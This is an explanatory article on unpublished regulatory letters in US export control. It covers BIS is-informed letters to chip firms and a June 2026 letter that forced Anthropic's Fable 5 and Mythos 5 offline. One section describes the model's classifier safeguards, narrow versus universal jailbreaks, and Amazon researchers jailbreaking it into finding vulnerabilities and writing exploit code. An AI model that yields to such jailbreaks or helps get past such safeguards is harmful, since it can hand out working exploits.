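# Non-public regulatory instruments in AI governance and what they cost in accountability

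## What is a non-public regulatory instrument?

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter bound only Anthropic, and no official journal published it.

Non-public regulatory instruments are letters, requests, guidance notes and license conditions that a government uses to direct a company without publishing them. The usual alternative is a published rule, a generally applicable legal requirement that appears in an official journal, which in the United States is the *Federal Register*. US agencies use non-public instruments in export control, where the Commerce Department decides which technology may leave the country, and in bank supervision, where examiners and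 banks correspond in confidence. In 2026 the practice extended to the release of frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time.

### Binding force, addressee and concealment

The label "secret order" is too coarse for non-public instruments, which differ in whether they are binding, whom they address, and what the government withholds. None of these features determines the others.

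An instrument binds in law when ignoring it is itself a violation. It binds in practice when a company could lawfully ignore it but would suffer for it in other ways, such as a slower permit or a worse relationship with its regulator. The best evidence on this second kind of force comes from *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), for which the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people in government, industry and advocacy groups across eight regulatory fields. He studied guidance, the general advice in which agencies explain how they intend to read the law or use their discretion. Guidance is not supposed to bind anyone, but Parrillo found that firms often face overwhelming pressure to follow it. The pressure depends on whether a firm needs the agency's approval before it can act, whether it must keep dealing with the same officials, whether its own staff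 favor compliance, and how much an enforcement case would hurt it even if it won. Where those factors are weak, as in much of the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work, firms feel freer to depart from guidance. He attributes most of the pressure to the way Congress built the regulatory schemes and little of it to bad faith among officials. His interviews concerned public guidance, so applying the finding to private letters requires an inference, but a small one, because a company that needs an export license depends on its regulator in the way he describes.

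A single agency can send private notices that differ widely in force. CM Trade Law's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) summarizes four that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, explained in July 2024: "supplier list" letters, Project Guardian requests, "red flag" letters and is-informed letters, which tell a company it now needs a license for a specified export. The duties range from resolving warning signs about a foreign customer to applying for a license before shipping. Other requests on their face bind nobody. A draft White House order on AI, which Lawfare, a website on national security law, analyzed in May 2026, included a section under which a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and could give the government access before release.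 A company may not feel able to decline such an offer, even though it is formally voluntary.

The addressee may be one firm, a few firms or everyone who fits a description, and this determines who is left uninformed. A firm that receives a letter normally knows what the government wants from it, but its competitors, customers and foreign partners may not know that the government wants anything from it.

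A government can hide an instrument's existence, its text, the reasons for it or its outcome, or any combination of these. The June letter was only partly concealed. Anthropic announced it the same day. The government did not release the text, but within days PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reported what was in it. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out three days later that the government had made neither its reason nor its legal basis public. The outcome did become public, and Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported the end of the restrictions on 30 June.

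The table classifies the main kinds of instrument along these dimensions, with two published kinds for comparison. It shows the usual case for each kind, and some instruments differ.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whom does it address? | What is usually hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | In law | Everyone who fits its description | Nothing |
| Published guidance | Not in law; often in practice | Everyone in the regulated field | Nothing, though it can be hard to find |
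| Confidential letter | In law if a statute stands behind it; otherwise in practice | One named company | Text and reasons; often existence |
| Private request | Not in law; sometimes in practice | One company or a few | Existence and terms |
| Undisclosed license condition | In law | The license holder | Text; sometimes the license itself |
| Confidential examination finding | In practice, with formal enforcement in reserve | The examined bank | Text and outcome; the practice of examining is public |

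Published guidance is a borderline case, because a document on a web page that no index lists is public in law but not much use to a small firm. Parrillo notes that nobody knows how much guidance exists, and that estimates for a given agency run to twenty, forty or even two hundred times the page count of its regulations. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Darklore Depository 2025*, an inventory by a group that campaigns against regulation, credits a 2019 executive order with making more than 100,000 guidance documents visible at one point, and complains that much of that transparency has since been lost.

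### Notice and comment

Notice and comment is the procedure US agencies normally use to make published rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the steps, and OpenJurist's *5 U.S.C. § 553* gives the current text. The agency first publishes a notice in the *Federal Register* that identifies its legal authority and gives either the terms of the proposed rule or the issues it covers. Since 2023 the notice must also include the web address of a plain-language summary of at most 100 words. Anyone interested may then submit data, views or arguments in writing. After considering them, the agency issues the rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose, ordinarily at least 30 days before it takes effect. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) explains that the agency must respond to significant comments and repeat the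 process to change or repeal the rule, and that people who think it broke the procedure can sue.

The procedure has wide exceptions. It does not apply to guidance or to rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function, and an agency may skip it for "good cause" when it finds that consulting the public would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts have read good cause narrowly, almost as an emergency power. Agencies that invoke it often issue an interim final rule, which is published and takes effect at once, with comments accepted afterwards. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a study by Congress's audit office, covers 116 major interim final rules from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for about 71 percent of these rules and asked for comments on 99 percent. The late comments may not matter much, because Hart-Curran and Kranz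 cite a 2020 count in which about 60 percent of the interim final rules since the early 1990s never reached a final version.

Export control is almost entirely outside the scheme. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which governs civilian technology with military uses, exempts functions under it, with narrow exceptions, from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on notice and comment and on judicial review (text on GovInfo). BIS can therefore publish a binding rule on AI models in the *Federal Register* without consulting the public first. Companies might fairly object that nobody had consulted them, but they could all read the rule. The June letter was open to two separate complaints, lack of consultation and secrecy.

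### Freedom-of-information requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), in force since 1967, gives any person the right to request unpublished records from a federal agency. The request must be in writing and reasonably describe the records. The agency searches for them, redacts whatever falls under one of nine exemptions and releases the rest, and the requester can appeal. Several exemptions closely fit non-public instruments, including those for classified national security information, confidential commercial information, information that another statute protects from disclosure, and information about the supervision of financial institutions. The Act also requires agencies to post some records without a request, including final orders in the cases they decide and policy statements not published in the *Federal Register*.

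According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), agencies received a record 1,707,197 FOIA requests in the 2025 fiscal year and ended it with 339,671 overdue, 27 percent more than a year earlier. Simple requests took 48.96 days on average. When agencies decided what to release, they released everything 18.9 percent of the time, something 74.82 percent of the time and nothing 6.28 percent of the time. These figures are a poor guide to regulatory letters, because the Department of Homeland Security alone received 60 percent of the requests and personal privacy accounted for about 61 percent of the exemptions that agencies claimed. Someone seeking a regulator's letter to a company faces an earlier obstacle, because they must know roughly what to ask for, and a letter is hard to describe if neither the agency nor the company has mentioned it.

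ECRA's list of exemptions does not include the freedom-of-information section, so export control remains subject to it. In practice, this gives the public little access, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the published rules that BIS administers, keep information about license applications confidential unless the Commerce Department's top leadership approves its release.

### Accountability

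The public administration scholar Mark Bovens argues in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that publication and accountability are different things. He was writing about the European Union, which critics accused of "accountability deficits". They used the word for things as different as transparency and courtesy in public service. Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough for an observer to check whether accountability was present in a given case.

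Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an agency or an official, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office that exposes waste, for example, usually leaves it to parliament to act. For Bovens, though, consequences must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only handing over information.

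Transparency does not meet this test, because an agency can publish a document that nobody in particular has to examine. Consultation does not meet it either, because it comes before a decision and accountability comes after. Notice and comment is therefore a form of participation, and freedom-of-information law at most provides material for some forum to use. Under the same definition, an agency is accountable for a secret letter if it must justify the letter to a judge or a congressional committee behind closed doors and could lose its case there, even if the public never reads the letter. Defenders of confidentiality may welcome this, but closed-door review does not provide the publicity that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted among the core tenets of the rule of law when it criticized the June directive.

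### Secret rules and confidential applications

A government may keep a general rule secret, or it may confidentially apply a public rule to one firm. The objections to these practices only partly overlap.

The White House's AI safety framework of August 2026 is an example of a secret general rule. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, the framework and the criteria for evaluating advanced models were finished but would not be released, and only a handful of large companies would learn the standards. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported the resentment this caused. Developers outside that group cannot plan for a standard they have never seen or argue against it.

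Export licenses, by contrast, are issued under public rules. Every exporter can read the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to learn when it needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then decides each application in confidence and tells the applicant the result, which protects the applicant's trade secrets and its customers' names. The objection that companies cannot know the rules therefore mostly does not apply. But outsiders cannot compare how BIS handles similar applicants, which raises a concern about equal treatment, and there is some doubt about whether officials actually follow the published rules. If many confidential decisions consistently follow an unpublished standard, that standard has become a secret rule.

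US law already distinguishes between people who knew of an unpublished requirement and people who did not. Under FOIA, as reproduced by the Department of the Interior, an agency may not hold a person to something it should have published in the *Federal Register* but did not, unless that person had "actual and timely notice" of its terms. Failure to publish can invalidate the agency's action, according to FindLaw's *Freedom of Information Act Guide, September 1998* (1998), but a challenger may lose if it cannot show that the omission harmed it or that it would have acted differently. A company that received the letter therefore has little to gain from this provision, but a competitor that an agency judged by the same unpublished standard might have a claim.

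The June letter fits neither description well. In form it looks like an application of existing law, because Just Security judged that it most likely rested on ECRA, which lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a license. But no export control had previously covered the two models, and Just Security called the breadth of the order unprecedented and could not tell why only Anthropic had received one. No one reading the statute on 11 June could have learned that it was about to be applied to these models.

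An instrument can also be partly public. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail of the White House framework should be classified. It suggests keeping the test benchmarks secret but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. Semafor was more critical of secret tests, observing that regulators do not approve drugs or check car safety that way, but its explanation was that the government did not yet have much of a worked-out method to hide.

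Officials have some reason to prefer acting privately. A letter takes effect on the day it arrives, and Just Security conceded that, without broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have no tool except one-off private directives. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The dispute is therefore more about whether governments need to act in secret than whether they may act quickly. Interim final rules already let an agency act immediately and in public. The question is what secrecy adds when a regulator faces fast-moving companies, and whether the gain is worth the loss in legitimacy, predictability and oversight.

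## How does an "is informed" letter work?

An is-informed letter imposes a license requirement on one company that its competitors may not share. The name comes from the EAR, where a section on military users abroad (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022) requires a license when an exporter "knows or is informed" that an item is meant for such a user. BIS informs exporters by letter. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was probably of this type, but BIS developed the practice for more conventional exports, and the best-documented letters concern chips.

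### The power in the regulations

Most US export licensing runs on published lists. The Commerce Control List sorts goods, software and technology into numbered classes by their technical characteristics, and exporters use it to check whether an item needs a license for its destination. The Entity List names foreign organizations to which exports may need a license whatever the item. Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) covers products that are harmless with most users but not all. It can require a license even for an ordinary product if the exporter knows the product is going to, for example, a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips.

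That leaves a gap where officials suspect a customer and the exporter does not. Several sections of Part 744 therefore let BIS impose a license requirement by notifying the exporter. The most relevant for AI chips is section 744.23(b), under which BIS may inform a person that a specific export to a certain end user needs a license because of "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" the supercomputing and chipmaking uses that the section restricts. BIS can choose to do this privately, "individually by specific notice," or publicly, by amending the EAR in the *Federal Register*. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give individual notice. The notice can be oral, but BIS must follow it with a signed written notice within two working days.

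The legal test is unacceptable risk, so BIS does not have to show that the exporter knew anything or that anyone has diverted an item. Paragraph (b) does not define "unacceptable" or set an expiry date for the notice, and it does not require BIS to publish the notice or hear from the company before issuing it.

The power behind "is informed" letters predates the contest over AI. In 2001, BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), already had it for exports that might serve nuclear activities abroad. BIS has since copied it into its rules on connected cars. Under *"Is-informed" notices* in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials can inform a carmaker or an importer of connectivity hardware that it needs specific authorization for a particular activity.

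### What the recipient must do

According to BIS (2024) guidance to industry, a letter includes the items or activities that now need a license, the policy BIS will apply when it reviews applications, and the way to apply. If BIS intends to refuse applications, the license requirement amounts to a ban. Under several of the Part 744 provisions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control Policy*, an exporter that receives notice while a shipment is in transit may not proceed with it without a license.

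The new requirement applies only to the recipient. Under section 744.23, the absence of a notice does not excuse other companies from the published prohibitions. Those companies must judge for themselves what they know about a customer, whereas BIS has already decided that question for the recipient.

Shipping without the license violates the EAR, like any other unlicensed export. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum per violation, whichever is greater. The government adjusts the fixed sum over time, and it was $364,992 when Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity* appeared. Civil liability does not depend on fault, which a federal appeals court confirmed in July 2022 when it ruled against the delivery company FedEx, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters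 Newsletter* (2022). Criminal liability requires a willful violation, and a company that had received a letter would struggle to claim it did not know about the license requirement.

BIS also sends softer letters, which can affect a company's behavior much as an is-informed letter does but don't create a license requirement. A "red flag" letter warns a company that one of its customers may have re-exported goods unlawfully. The company must then resolve the doubt before it ships again. If it ships without doing so and without a license, BIS counts the warning against it in any later enforcement case. A Project Guardian request asks companies to watch for a particular buyer or product, and those that volunteer information in response earn credit even in cases about unrelated conduct. A cautious firm may well treat such a letter as a ban on the customer, but it keeps the right to investigate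 and decide, which the recipient of an is-informed letter loses.

### How a letter ends

The traditional letter named one suspect customer, and BIS later put the name on a public list. A charging document from July 2025, the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, describes such a case. Cadence makes software for designing chips. On 2 November 2021 BIS wrote to it that a Chinese customer, Central South CAD Center, posed an unacceptable risk of acting as a front for the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that had been on the Entity List since 2015. BIS added the customer to the Entity List as an alias of the university on 28 June 2022. For almost eight months, then, the warning was in force but other exporters could not look it up. (Cadence had dropped the customer in 2020, and the criminal case concerned sales before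 the letter.)

A restriction on a whole class of products can become a published rule. "We look to codify any restrictions that are in is-informed letters," a senior Commerce official told Reuters (Freifeld and Alper, 2022, *Biden to hit China with broader curbs*). The official described this as the general practice, but paragraph (b) does not require it. BIS can also withdraw a letter by sending another one, or leave it in force indefinitely.

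### The 2022 letters to Nvidia and AMD

In 2022, BIS sent letters telling three makers of chipmaking equipment, KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials, to stop supplying Chinese factories that made chips with processes finer than 14 nanometers, unless they obtained licenses. Then, in August, it sent letters to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and its rival AMD.

The public learned of the Nvidia letter because the company disclosed it to shareholders in a securities filing on 31 August. Nvidia reported that it could no longer sell its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to Chinese customers without a license, which put up to $400 million in sales at risk. Fortune (2022) reported from the filing that the government wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese and Russian military equipment and had given Nvidia no assurance that it would grant licenses. The next day Nvidia announced that the government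 had privately authorized some of what the letter stopped. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022), Nvidia could carry out the exports it needed to keep developing the H100, support US customers of the A100 until March 2023 and fill orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023.

Former officials say timing drove the choice of a letter. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about the controls, reported that President Biden had approved them by early 2022. Negotiations to bring in Japan and the Netherlands were moving slowly, and Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, which officials wanted to restrict before Chinese companies could buy it. Then China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit on 2 August, which one former official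 said "clarified" the need to move quickly. The officials gave this account years later and mostly anonymously. By their own account, the policy had been ready in outline for months, so the urgency came partly from slow diplomacy and Nvidia's production schedule. Their reason for not waiting is still sensible, since chips are hard to get back once they reach a Chinese data center.

BIS rarely confirms that such letters exist, but in September it said that it had sent is-informed letters to specific companies about AI chips for China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *McCaul Seeks BIS Licensing, Operating Info in Oversight Push* (2022). In October, however, when someone at a public briefing asked about the letters to Nvidia and AMD, the assistant secretary for export administration replied that BIS could not comment on whether it had issued specific letters (Kendler, *Written Presentation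 of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2022).

The briefing was about the interim final rule that replaced the letters. BIS released it on 7 October 2022 and published it in the *Federal Register* six days later as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), with comments open until 12 December. The rule turned the restrictions in the letters into general ones, as Hogan Lovells noted in *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022). Its chip provisions set thresholds for computing speed and for the rate of data transfer between chips. Anyone could now measure a product against them, including Intel and startups such as Cerebras that wanted to compete with Nvidia and AMD.

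The letters left a gap until the chip provisions took effect. A questioner told Kendler that the firms that build Nvidia's and AMD's chips into computers had received no letters, and asked whether they could keep shipping those computers to China until the rule's new classes came into force on 21 October. She said yes. So for seven weeks after Nvidia's announcement, a server maker without a letter could send China a computer containing a chip that Nvidia itself could not ship there. Everyone in the industry knew by then why the government objected to such sales, but BIS accepted that this knowledge did not bind firms without letters.

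In November, Michael McCaul, then the top Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked the Commerce Department why some firms with relevant products had received letters and others had not, and why some seemed to have carve-outs and grace periods. He also asked for the procedure BIS used to choose recipients. He supported tougher controls on China, but complained that Congress could not tell whether BIS was applying them "fairly across all market players". The form of the letters created that difficulty, since the text of a rule would have shown whom it covered.

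### More frequent and broader letters

In September 2022 the law firm Lowenstein Sandler told clients that BIS rarely used is-informed letters. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer at Pillsbury, described them as increasingly common. She said BIS was using them to get ahead of its own rulemaking on emerging technologies, including semiconductors and quantum technology. Recipients resented the letters, she said, because BIS did not always send them to competitors, so a company could lose the Chinese market while a rival with a similar product kept it. The Semiconductor Industry Association had also objected to the 2022 letters. Fischer's account of their growing use is based on her own practice, and BIS publishes no count of letters that would test it. The unequal treatment she described follows from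 the fact that each letter binds only its recipient.

The letters of 2025 were also broader. In April, Nvidia and AMD disclosed new license requirements on chips for China, including the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market after earlier controls blocked its faster chips. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025), the restrictions appeared to come from is-informed letters and rested on a risk of diversion to Chinese supercomputers. They covered sales to all countries under a US arms embargo and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in one. The law firm attributed the use of letters to BIS's desire to act quickly and prevent stockpiling while it worked out a new policy. A published proposal would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chips before the restrictions took effect.

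In May BIS wrote to the three main suppliers of chip-design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. Cadence disclosed that it now needed a license whenever a party to a transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere, according to TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license* (2025). The 2021 letter to Cadence had concerned one customer in one city. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) called this a novel use of the tool because BIS had treated China itself as the diversion risk. Chinese customers could keep using software they had already installed, but the suppliers could not send them updates or patches. The law firm connected the letters to US negotiations with China over rare earth minerals and said the government might retract them if relations improved.

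BIS did retract the restrictions. On 2 July, forty days after the first letter, it told Cadence that the requirement no longer applied, effective immediately, as TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice* (2025) reported. In August the government also reversed the H20 ban in exchange for a share of the revenue. BIS had based both restrictions on the risk that Chinese military users or supercomputer builders would get the products. That risk is unlikely to have changed much in a few months, but the trade talks had moved. In 2022 the letters had served as a bridge to a published rule that would bind everyone. In 2025 the government imposed and lifted broad restrictions by letter, without changing the regulations that other companies read. An official might answer that this is an advantage, because a government in negotiations needs measures it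 can undo, and a letter is easy to undo.

### Sales to Chinese companies outside China

On Sunday 31 May 2026, BIS posted a one-page document on its website, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS stated that exporters needed a license to sell AI chips to companies that have their headquarters in China but operate elsewhere, such as the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company, and had needed one since 2023. Many exporters had been unsure because of how the published text had changed.

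The requirement took effect on 17 November 2023 as paragraph (a)(3) of section 744.23. A license was necessary if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips were going to a third country. The requirement covered the most powerful chips, which the regulations label ".a", and a less powerful ".b" class.

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for exports of the most powerful chips to destinations worldwide. Since a worldwide requirement would cover Chinese subsidiaries anyway, BIS moved the ".a" chips from section 744.23 to section 742.6, which contained the new system, and left the ".b" chips where they were.

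The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new compliance requirements. It did not formally rescind the rule, as Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) pointed out, and it did not move the ".a" chips back. An exporter who looked up the control on Chinese-owned buyers in section 744.23 would now find only the weaker chips there. The strongest were in section 742.6, inside the system that BIS had said it would not enforce.

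BIS holds that the old requirement never lapsed. It says the AI Diffusion Rule merely transferred an existing duty, and that the promise not to enforce covered only the destination-based requirements the rule had added. On this reading, the buyer's Chinese headquarters was still a reason to need a license. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) accepted this view, as did Greenberg Traurig, although both firms were advising exporters, who have good reason to be cautious.

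Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who worked on technology policy under Biden, disagreed. In Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*, he argued that Chinese companies had very likely been buying the chips at scale, and that "all of this was legal" because BIS had not updated its regulations to state clearly what it was enforcing.

BIS has the better case on the text alone. An agency does not repeal a rule by announcing that it will not enforce it, and the license requirement was still printed in section 742.6. McGuire is more persuasive on whether exporters had fair warning. BIS had a year to print one sentence in the *Federal Register* and did not. Because civil liability is strict, a company that had honestly misread the announcement could owe penalties. BIS seemed aware of the problem, because it told legitimate data center operators that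 the guidance did not require them to stop using the chips they had. It also referred exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig took as a possible sign of enforcement to come.

Freifeld and Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters that, according to an Nvidia official, the guidance changed nothing for the company because the Commerce Department had already imposed the license requirement on it by letter. If that is right, BIS had told the dominant supplier plainly what the published rules left unclear. The Reuters report does not include the letter's date or text, and the BIS statement it quotes does not mention a letter. AMD did not respond to the reporters, so they could not establish whether Nvidia's main rival had received the same instruction.

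If only Nvidia had received a letter, it would have had to refuse a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, while AMD's lawyers would have had to interpret section 742.6 and the enforcement announcement for themselves. A careful firm might have refused as well, but a less careful one could have made the sale and pointed to the announcement if anyone objected. The company with the clearest instructions would then lose business to whichever competitor was willing to take the most legal risk, and neither could be sure what the other had been told.

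The same problem extends down the supply chain, as it did with the computer makers in 2022. A letter to Nvidia does not by itself bind a distributor or server maker that has already bought Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's account and McGuire's may therefore both be true, if Nvidia refused to sell its advanced Blackwell processors to Chinese subsidiaries and the subsidiaries got them from somebody else. That is an inference, since Freifeld and Potkin did not identify any sellers. They quoted one industry source who put the exports in the hundreds of thousands of chips, but they called the true number unclear, and a single anonymous estimate is weak evidence. They also reported that BIS acted after an unsigned paper about the loophole, dated two days earlier, had circulated in Washington. So BIS made the correction when outsiders drew attention to the published text. The private letter had evidently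 not prompted BIS to check whether everyone else understood the rule in the same way.

If the letter existed, BIS's defenders can fairly say that it worked, because it stopped the largest supplier from using an ambiguity that BIS had not yet cleared up. But a letter that restrains one company also makes it easier to put off fixing the rule for the others. Had Nvidia been free to sell under the same ambiguous text, it would have had strong reasons to ask BIS publicly what the text meant.

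BIS has clarified the published rules only in part. On 17 June it issued *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), which answered a single question, confirming that the guidance also covers computers and other products containing ".a" chips. It did not address contract chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC. A separate BIS rule, adopted in January 2025, made these companies presume that advanced chips they produced for others needed a license unless they completed certain checks on the customer. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, argued that this rule depends on the worldwide license requirement and lost its force when BIS stopped enforcing that requirement. She also wrote that the June document's filename had first referred to the chipmakers' rule and later changed without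 explanation. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had testified that supplying advanced chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls, but by her account he had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. Warren asked him to produce, by 7 August, every is-informed letter and advisory opinion since May 2025 about whether companies needed licenses for these sales. With those documents, her committee could find out which sellers had private instructions beyond the published text.

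## What happened when a letter took two AI models offline?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used an is-informed letter to restrict two AI models that run on remote servers, which customers use over the internet without ever holding a copy. Earlier letters had stopped companies from shipping chips or design software. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide that night, and Commerce took eighteen days and two more letters to undo what the first had done.

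### The release and the report from Amazon

Anthropic had warned since April that its Mythos models were too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave them only to selected companies and agencies, which used them to repair their own systems in a program called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released a newer model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 added guardrails that stopped it answering certain questions, including some on cybersecurity and biology, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported.

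The guardrails relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model answered it instead. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that anyone who got past them would at first reach only routine security work. It expected some people to get past them. Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of jailbreak, or technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Narrow jailbreaks unlock one behavior, while universal ones unlock a wide range. The company said at the launch that no developer could rule out either kind.

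US officials knew the release was coming. Anthropic had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute. An executive order of 2 June had also invited developers to show the government new models before release, but it explicitly did not require a license, and officials had not yet written its procedures.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a major supplier of its computing, then found a jailbreak. By prompting Fable 5, its researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon, who said that the subject came up during a scheduled call with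 White House officials about something else, and that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every leading model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies had contacted officials by Friday morning.

### From the phone calls to the shutdown

An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that in a 1 p.m. call the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. According to Digital Today's summary of Politico's reconstruction, three calls with about six senior officials followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow and not a serious threat. The administration had the National Security Agency review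 Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. Bessent told Amodei he was making the wrong decision. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

The 90-minute deadline seems to have come from the earlier phone call, not the letter. The sources close to Anthropic place it in the call, and the company says the letter took effect immediately. Some later accounts, including HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), instead describe the 90 minutes as the time the letter allowed for compliance. The demand by telephone to withdraw a product had no evident legal force, whereas Lutnick backed the letter with criminal and civil penalties.

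The letter required a license before Anthropic gave either model to any "foreign person", which in the export regulations means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. This included people inside the United States, because under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there counts as an export to that person's home country. A French engineer using Fable 5 in California was therefore treated like a user in Paris, and so were Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic already blocked access from China, but it had no reliable way to check the nationality of everyone else, and each wrong guess could have been an unlicensed export. By about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users, although the letter had not ordered a shutdown.

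Lutnick apparently intended this. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, reported that Amodei told Lutnick in a call that evening that the order made it impossible to keep the model available. "That's the point," Lutnick replied, according to people familiar with the conversation. If they are right, Commerce used a power over foreigners' access to recall a product from Americans as well, which export law does not directly let it do. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that the change was meant to make compliance possible.

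### What officials and Anthropic dispute

Most accounts of that Friday come from unnamed people on one side or the other. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, made the fullest on-the-record case for the administration, which Tom's Hardware summarized in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic made its case in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The two sides' accounts conflict on at least five points.

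| Point in dispute | Officials and their allies | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance for release | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway | The government helped test Fable 5 and explicitly approved its release |
| Warning before the letter | Officials begged the company for hours to cooperate | The government made a sudden demand and gave no details |
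| Response to the demand | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything |
| Seriousness of the jailbreak | It gave access to what amounted to a cyber weapon | It found minor flaws that other public models could also find |
| Suspected Chinese access | It was part of the reason for acting | Officials did not raise it in the talks about the jailbreak |

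The dispute over whether Anthropic refused is partly about words. Fable 5 was still running when the letter arrived, almost three hours after the 90-minute deadline, so Anthropic did not withdraw it on demand. But Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who said it had not refused to repair the model. An official complained to the same outlet that Anthropic had said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. The source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Even thezvi, who considered the government's technical case nonsense, thought Anthropic should have taken the model down while it argued.

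Anthropic's claim that it had explicit approval, reported in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), is hard to assess because no procedure for approving a model existed yet. A source close to the company had earlier told Axios only that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object, which is a much weaker claim. Neither side has produced a document.

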